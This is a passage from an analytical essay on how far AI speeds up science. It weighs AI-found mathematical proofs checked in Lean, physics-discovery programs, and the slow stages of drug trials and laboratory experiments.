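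They then ran a symbolic regression on the interactions. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, as in Pinker's argument about theories, and searching for one directly in the orbits would have taken orders of magnitude longer. The network had already reduced the problem to the force between two bodies. The program tested over a hundred million formulas, and the best one had the form of Newton's law.

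This formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers used it to estimate the masses again, the average error fell from about 9% to 1.6%. They add that the formula could model a galaxy, whereas the network is accurate only on inputs like those it was trained on. The formula therefore has reach, but the program supplied only part of it, because somebody still has to propose that a formula fitted to 31 bodies holds for every mass in the universe.

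Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method worked only because they had built in so much physics. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, tried to build in less. Their program received 46 simulated experiments with springs, sloping planes and balls, some of which represented planets. It had positions, times and the geometry of each set-up, along with algebra and calculus, but no concept of mass, force or energy. It defined new quantities as it went. When a law that held in several experiments failed in another, the program looked for a simple term to add. For example, kinetic energy is conserved when balls collide but not when a spring is involved, so the program added a term for the spring's energy. In 1,200 attempts it found on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the law of gravitation.

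Fang and colleagues overstate it when they describe the program as working without prior physical knowledge. They chose experiments that isolate one or a few effects, and they labelled the balls and springs. As titotal argued about the falling apple, isolating an effect is a large part of the work. The program also defined mass in two ways, by how far a ball stretches a spring and how fast it bobs up and down on one. It found that the two always agree and dropped one as redundant. Einstein thought the same agreement needed an explanation, and it led him to general relativity.

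Even so, these programs are enough to keep us from concluding that computation cannot find explanations. The transformer's failure shows only that a machine can predict very well without finding the explanation.

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

All of these systems rediscovered a law that their builders already knew, so the builders could choose assumptions that suited it. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 22 simulated worlds with invented laws. In some, gravity fades unusually fast or switches direction over time. Others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. A model places particles, receives data on how they move, and can repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. Another language model marks the explanation against a physicist's answer. A submission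 passes if the program's error is below 10% and the explanation scores at least nine out of ten.

The best of the eleven models passed about half of the worlds, so language models can find some laws that are not in any textbook. The models consistently failed where something was hidden, such as a second kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues think it was fitting the data without revising its explanation. They also cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of how AI agents reason in eight sciences. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases, and a refutation led them to revise their beliefs in only 26%, though they sometimes still reached the right answer.

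A simulated experiment needs little computing, so slow tests cannot explain these failures. Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version in which the computer placed the particles at random. The open-source models did about as well with these random experiments as with their own, so they gained almost nothing from choosing. In a real laboratory, where each experiment might take a month, choosing this poorly would waste a lot of time.

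## Proofs found by AI in 2026

Checking a mathematical proof takes only calculation, so mathematicians don't have to wait for an eclipse or a batch of test wafers. In 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and computers checked the most important of the proofs step by step.

### How a proof checker works

Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013, is a programming language for writing proofs. It treats a mathematical statement as a type, like the labels that mark data in an ordinary program as numbers or text. A proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks that every part of a proof has the right type and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, much as an ordinary programming language rejects a program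 that multiplies a number by a name.

The checker is a small program, and its result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. Mathematicians need not trust even this program, because they can export a proof and run it through checkers that other people have written (de Moura, 2025). They do have to make sure that the statement in Lean means what they think it means, because if they mistranslate a conjecture, Lean may accept a correct proof of a different statement. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks only that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system.

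Until recently, translating a proof into such a language was very slow. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After about four years the referees were 99% certain that the proof was right, but they could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led an eleven-year project to write a version that a computer could check in full. In September 2026 an OpenAI model wrote such a version of a proof about fluids in 17 hours. By then mathematicians had built a large shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how every addition makes later proofs easier to write.

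Cheap checking makes large searches useful. Suppose an AI system writes 5,000 attempts at a proof, each with one chance in a thousand of being right. The probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

But somebody still has to find the five correct proofs among about 5,000 attempts. A mathematician who needed a week to check each attempt would take almost a century to check them all. A second AI system that wrongly accepted one bad proof in a hundred would pass about fifty bad proofs along with the five correct ones. Lean would pass only the correct ones. It can also check individual steps, so one agent can prove a small step and thousands of others can build on it without checking it again.

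### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen, along with an account of the work, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit.

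OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved others from the remaining prize problems to join them. It also used another AI tool to collect the most useful findings from each group and share them with the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

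Credit remains in dispute because OpenAI started after hearing rumours about unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work before it was released. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year on an approach that Scientific American traces to two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who noticed that an often-overlooked part of the equations might be enough to make them break down.

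On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger proof that needs no outside force, made with heavy use of AI. The mathematician Terence Tao outlined their strategy the same day. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats a pattern on smaller and smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it (Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). This was one of the routes experts had expected to work.

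### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that only some of the results came with a Lean proof, so mathematicians had to check the rest themselves.

In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. But he added that the model had solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

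One of the manuscripts gave a faster way to multiply two square tables of numbers. For tables with n rows and n columns, the school method takes about n³ steps, and OpenAI's takes about n²·²⁵. On 24 November the company proved that no method can do essentially better. Aaronson (2026) admits in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any such limit above n² to be much easier than settling P versus NP. An AI system cannot prove a limit like this by trying methods one by one, because the proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

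A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately proved another limit, Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table in much the same way as the more familiar determinant. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only as a power of the table's size, and the two companies proved that the permanent needs more than that.

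### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". There are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed number above zero. Computer scientists used this proposal, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that many other problems are hard too.

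OpenAI refuted it in late October with a method that takes roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The O stands for a constant factor. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. But it shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is still 0.97 for a million variables and 0.84 for a trillion. Older methods already needed only about 2^(0.39n) steps. On that assumption, the new one would overtake them only when a problem had more variables than there are atoms in the observable universe.

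Anthropic published its own refutation, which the hosting website labels as mostly AI-written, with human understanding of "some parts". An internal Claude model had found its core on 16 October, using 14 million tokens and no human input (Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026)). OpenAI's agents needed about 9,000 times as much text for Navier–Stokes, so solving a famous problem does not always take an enormous search.

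### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, a function called the zeta function equals zero only at points on one line. If he was right, the estimate can never be far wrong. Below a trillion, for instance, the error could be at most about 1.1 million.

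On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalization of it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. On 21 November independent mathematicians announced that they had run it through several proof checkers and that every step was valid.

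Williams also describes a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it when computers finished checking a proof hundreds of times as long.

### How far understanding kept up

People understood at least one of these results within days. Two days after OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Fortnow linked to proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had given up some of the method's speed for a simpler argument. By 22 November Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for readers outside the field in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

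People understood what would follow from the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture before anyone had proved it. In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved it with an unreleased Anthropic model and published a complete Lean version (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture is roughly that if a simple enough formula takes in many yes-or-no inputs and its result varies, at least one input must have a noticeable effect on the result. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential input, then the next, until the rest hardly matter. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proved years earlier that the conjecture would imply this limit, and most people in the field did not believe in such speed-ups anyway, according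 to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture was very hard to read. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In messages that Aaronson published the day after OpenAI's release, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said the proof read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Moshkovitz could not follow it without AI help, and had to ask a language model to gather one set of claims scattered across the paper.

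The Riemann proof is even harder to understand. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) collects mathematicians' reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". James Maynard was more hopeful, and thought it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

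Human proofs can be hard to understand too. In 1985, as a new graduate student, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing" (Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026)). He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. But Håstad presumably knew why the argument worked and could have explained it to Fortnow. With an AI-written proof, there may be nobody to ask, though Fortnow points out that readers can now ask an AI system for help with a difficult step.

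Publishing has started to change as a result. Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they can explain it. For its 2027 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will require a video in which at least one author explains the paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organizers also limited each author to five submissions. The previous two meetings had about 800 submissions each, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

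### The older argument about computer proofs

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years ago. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest such map. They listed almost two thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to check that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest to need five colours, so no map needs five.

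Nobody could check all of this by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians were accepting the theorem partly on experimental evidence from a computer run. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker could verify in full. That resolved the remaining doubts about whether the theorem was true, but it gave no short reason why four colours are enough.

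William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had less to do with the doubts than with a continuing desire to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem is true. He measured progress by how far mathematicians advance human understanding. As a young man he had quickly proved many theorems about foliations, an area of geometry, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the area, having heard that he was cleaning it out. Thurston thought there was more to discover there, and that he had given people results when they also needed his ways of thinking.

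Tao (2026) similarly warned on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. This is plausible because mathematicians often value a hard problem for the methods they invent while trying to solve it. But the quick simplifications of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result suggest that a surprising answer can also attract people to a field.

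Philosophers distinguish proofs that show why a theorem is true from proofs that show only that it is. A simple example is the formula for adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

In one proof, we check that the formula works for n = 1, and then that if it works for any number, it also works for the next. This is completely convincing, but it doesn't seem to show where the formula comes from. In another proof, we write the numbers from 1 to n forwards in one row and backwards in the row below. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and each row adds up to half of that. This proof shows that the formula depends on the even spacing of the numbers, so the same method works for 3, 7, 11, 15. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a particular property of the objects involved, and lets us see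 how the theorem would change if that property did. Dellsén's account of understanding in science has a similar requirement.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) apply a related distinction to Navier–Stokes, between a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use. They argue that OpenAI provided an answer but not yet a real solution. Duede had argued earlier that a scientist can get an idea from an opaque source as long as there is another way to justify it. A Lean check provides that justification, so the later argument has to depend on what else mathematicians want from a proof. They do want more, but it seems too strict to say that the problem remains unsolved. Many papers in number theory prove that something is true if the Riemann hypothesis is. Those results now hold unconditionally, even though nobody can yet explain why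 the hypothesis is true.

### What happens when testing is almost free

The Riemann proof is new knowledge in Pinker's broad sense, and it was found before anyone could explain it, so it counts against the explanation claim, though less clearly than AlphaFold 2 does. Mathematicians may still find an explanation in its 17 million lines, because every line of a proof gives a reason for a later one. After a very early look, Tao reports that the proof seems to draw on the full power of modern number theory and geometry.

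The 2026 results count more strongly against Pinker's argument that possible theories multiply too fast for a quicker search to help. Possible proofs multiply just as fast. With ten options at each step, there are 10³⁰ ways to write a thirty-step proof. But if a mathematician or an AI system can divide the proof into ten parts of three steps each, and check each part separately, there are at most 10 × 10³ = 10,000 sequences to try. Choosing the right parts takes skill, and AI systems evidently have a good deal of it. Fortnow used to think of easy proof-finding as one of the benefits of discovering that P = NP, but he now writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that AI finds proofs without that discovery. The skill has limits, since OpenAI's model failed to solve more than nine in ten of the problems behind the October release.

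The proofs of 2026 support the testing claim, since hardly anyone would have believed a proof of 17 million lines without Lean. They count against the pace claim if the aim is to find out what is true, because computers checked in hours or days what used to take referees years. If the aim is human understanding, reading and simplifying the proofs is now the slow part, although AI systems can help with that too.

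Some mathematical ideas also take much longer to test than a proof. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) gives the example of a lecture in which Riemann introduced a new way of thinking about curved space. Its value became clear over decades, for example when Einstein used it for general relativity, and no training method based on quick success could have rewarded it at the time. Avigad also thought that AI systems were solving problems by combining existing techniques. His essay appeared the day before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, and Moshkovitz's comment that the unique games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" suggests that Avigad's view was already out of date.

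A computer can check a proof without outside information, because the proof's validity depends only on the definitions and rules in it. Testing whether a drug works requires facts about human bodies that nobody has entered into a computer and that, in many cases, nobody knows. This difference is a reason to doubt the forecasters who, because of these results, expect similar speed in other fields.

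The Navier–Stokes proof identifies a situation in which the equations stop describing fluids correctly, because they predict infinite speed and no real fluid can move infinitely fast. The agents could establish this in 88 hours without a physical experiment. To find out what a real fluid does as it approaches that point, physicists would need to run an experiment with a tank and instruments, and faster computation would not shorten the experiment itself.

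## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials

A proof checker can't answer most questions in biology and medicine, just as it can't answer the question about the real fluid. Somebody has to grow the cells or treat the patients. If the pace claim holds anywhere, it should hold in these fields. When AI speeds up the thinking but not the testing, untested ideas should pile up, and there are signs that this has begun.

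### More ideas than tests

In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues reported on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of about 2,690 specialized models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and they put most of this time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

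Suppose a laboratory used to think of twelve ideas a year and can test ten. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 24, the backlog grows by fourteen a year instead of two, but the laboratory still tests only ten. It will make more discoveries only if it picks better ideas to test. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not measure how good the hypotheses were. We therefore can't learn from it whether laboratories are picking better ones. Codreanu suspects that many of the hypotheses are worth considering. But about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so AI may be adding some ideas that are likely to be right but not very important.

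Checking the AI's output also takes time. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. A biologist checking what a protein does has to make it and test it in a living system, so in biology checking the output often means doing the experiment.

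Google ran the study with researchers at MIT, and most of the authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which develop such tools. They recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The scientists also estimated the seven hours themselves, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a trial that the evaluation group METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. The growing backlog is easier to believe because Google has little reason to exaggerate it, though most of the scientists did not report one.

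*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, reports a similar pattern of use, with reading and writing accounting for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, mostly because it would help them finish research tasks faster. Finishing those tasks faster would speed up discovery only if they were what held it back.

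### Ten years for one drug

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In 2019 Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, used its programs to search gene activity data and published research for a protein that might drive the scarring. The programs selected one called TNIK. Other programs then generated molecules that might block it, and chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of these in cells and animals. The company chose the drug now called rentosertib in February 2021, after about 18 months. It estimates that older methods usually take two and a half to four years.

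| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the protein and the molecule | 2019 to February 2021 | About 18 months |
| Further safety studies before the first human trial | February to November 2021 | 9 months |
| Trials in healthy volunteers and preparation for patients | November 2021 to mid-2023 | About 19 months |
| Phase 2a trial, from first patient to first results | Mid-2023 to November 2024 | About 17 months |
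| From those results to the start of phase 3 | November 2024 to July 2026 | 20 months |

The phase 2a trial was small and mainly tested whether the drug was safe. A team led by Xu Zuojun of Peking Union Medical College Hospital randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Side effects were about equally common in every group, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). The doctors also measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath. MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres with the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres with the placebo.

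This is promising, but those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients. The published 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. On 7 July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the phase 3 trial, which should show whether the drug works. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt (2026) that the drug will be "the first and only of its kind" if it beats the standard treatment and changes the course of the disease (*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

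Another drug for the same disease, nerandomilast, took about three years to go from the start of phase 3 to US approval in October 2025. If rentosertib takes as long, it will reach patients in 2029, ten years after the search began. With four years of conventional discovery, the project would have taken twelve and a half years, so AI would have made it about 1.25 times faster. Even if computers had found the molecule instantly, the other stages would have taken eight and a half years.

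So far this is what Pinker would predict, except that biology did not determine how long most of these stages took. Each patient in the phase 2a trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted about 17 months because hospitals had to find the patients and start them at different times. Phase 3 began 20 months after that, even though the company had decided to skip an intermediate trial in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. A faster computer does not remove these delays, but more hospitals, more money or quicker decisions might.

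The trials also show that needing a test is different from needing an explanation. Insilico chose its drug using a rough explanation of why blocking TNIK should help. But a randomized trial compares patients who get a drug with patients who don't, so it can show that the drug works even if the explanation is wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. The evidence from medicine therefore supports the testing claim much more strongly than the explanation claim.

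### An enzyme system found in a day

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had asked the agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and had given them a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after 21.5 hours the agents had collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and written 19 reports for people to read.

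An agent produced the most interesting report after noticing a repeating pattern in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a DNA sequence about 200 letters long. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

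Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. They found that the repeats are copied into separate short pieces of RNA, which suggests that the repeats have a function. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system is for. Anthropic formed the research group in the spring, so the search, the later analysis and these first experiments together took at most about six months.

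The agents' search corresponds to the first step in the history of CRISPR, which gives an idea of what may come next. Japanese researchers came across CRISPR's repeats in 1987. In 2005 biologists noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses and guessed that it was part of a defence system, which an experiment confirmed in 2007. Gene editing followed in 2012, and the first medicine based on it was approved in 2023. Biologists found the match with viral DNA by searching databases, which agents could have done in hours once the databases contained enough viruses, so experiments don't account for all of the 36 years between the first step and the medicine.

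Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude "autonomously discovered" the system. However, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes that the technical report separates the search, which ran without human intervention, from the later analysis, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said AI systems like Claude are good at "grunt work" when experts organize it, and pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

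Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafts. Mestre worries that the information was used to train the model, though he told CNN that he cannot show this, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them.

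If nothing leaked, the agents took a day to notice something that a specialist team had noticed only after years of studying these enzymes. A leak would make that comparison much weaker evidence about speed. Either way, the agents could work so quickly only because other people had already collected and sequenced the DNA, much as AlphaFold's developers had an archive of measured structures.

Other critics doubt that finding the pattern was the hard part. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* ("When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?") quotes a biologist who wrote, in a widely shared post endorsed by the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. That seems right in this case. ART is new knowledge in Pinker's broad sense, but nobody understands it yet, and biologists will need many more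 experiments to find out what it does.

### A century of biology in ten years

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that experiments are slow. He lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He still expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

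In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei imagines AI that would do everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments, with millions of copies able to work at once. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that better researchers could have made many of them years earlier. He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs don't work very well, so trials need many patients to detect any effect.

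A standard approximation shows how much this last point could matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of δ between two groups, a trial needs about

16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each group, where σ measures how much patients vary. The rentosertib results suggest a σ of about 180 millilitres, and the difference between the drug and the placebo was about 119. A trial would need about 37 patients per group to detect this reliably, roughly twice as many as it had. A drug that worked twice as well would need only nine. That would save a lot of recruiting, but it would not shorten the treatment itself.

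Amodei's best example is the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. The trial was quick partly because the disease was spreading fast and the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. But governments also paid companies to begin manufacturing before the results were in, and scientists had already spent years studying related viruses. Trials can therefore be much faster than usual, and their speed depends a lot on money and organization.

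If half of research time goes into waiting, a tenfold speed-up would require scientists to cut the waiting to a fifth, even if thinking were instant. If waiting takes up four-fifths of the time, as in drug development, they would have to cut it to an eighth. Scientists can run many projects side by side, so a century's worth of new drugs could perhaps arrive in a decade without any one drug being developed ten times faster. But ten years is too short for two projects as long as rentosertib's to run one after the other, and a cure that depends on several discoveries, each building on the last, would be hard to reach in that time.

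### Faster experiments

Robots can run more experiments at once and spend less time between them. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported an automated chemistry laboratory that collected at least ten times as much data as similar ones. Older systems wait for each reaction to settle before measuring it, which takes up to an hour. The new one changes the mixture continuously and takes a measurement every half second.

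In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to an automated laboratory to look for a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over only six rounds and cut the cost by about 40%. Automation helps most when one round can contain thousands of experiments, but the model still couldn't learn from a round until its results were available.

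Protein design shows a similar split. Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Designing one from scratch used to take months. Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and over 20% of its designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15% that the company considers typical. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, a stage that still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Raising the success rate from 12.5% to 20% reduces the average number of designs a laboratory must test to find one that works from eight to five. Because the laboratory can test them all together, testing fewer designs saves more money than time.

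Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing firms, says its automated equipment runs experiments many times faster and cheaper than people working by hand. This is the company's claim about its own product, and the gain doesn't extend to all experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that laboratories can automate mostly some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder. Using robots to feed mice, for example, doesn't shorten the months that mice take to grow old.

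### Simulating cells instead of growing them

A good enough simulation could replace an experiment. AlphaFold already does this for many protein structures, and biologists would like to do the same for whole cells. They could then simulate the effect of switching off a gene instead of switching it off and waiting for the result.

In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested several neural networks, some trained on data from millions of cells, that predict how a cell's gene activity responds when researchers alter its genes. For comparison, they predicted the effect of altering two genes together by adding up the effects of altering each one alone, which requires no training. None of the networks did better than this. Adding up the effects cannot predict what happens when two genes affect each other, and those are the cases for which biologists would most need a simulation.

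Newer models may well do better. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures, which vary little between laboratories, whereas a cell's response depends on its type, age and surroundings. To train a reliable simulation of cells, biologists would first have to run a very large number of experiments, so the delay would come before the discoveries rather than between them. Automated laboratories are one way to run that many experiments.

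### Choosing what to test

Choosing better drugs to test could save more time than using faster robots, because about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval. If AI could raise the success rate from one in ten to one in five, companies would need half as many trials for each approved drug. The evidence that AI can do this is limited. A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 trials 80 to 90% of the time, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, where researchers start to learn whether a drug works, about 40% had passed, close to the usual rate, and only ten drugs had reached that phase.

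AI systems have sometimes picked good ideas in laboratory research. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had reached the same answer after about ten years but had not yet published it. They had spent most of those years on work that also ruled out other answers, and the system could read one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of the solution. Still, a laboratory that started with the right hypothesis could have skipped many experiments. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts three areas of biomedicine in which experiments have supported the system's ideas, but adds that the list of confirmed AI discoveries "remains short".

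Laboratories with a backlog of thousands of ideas would also need a good way to rank them. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Other models' ratings of the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists'. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the best of the others. However, the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained to agree with them may learn the same bias, and only experiments can show which ideas are right.

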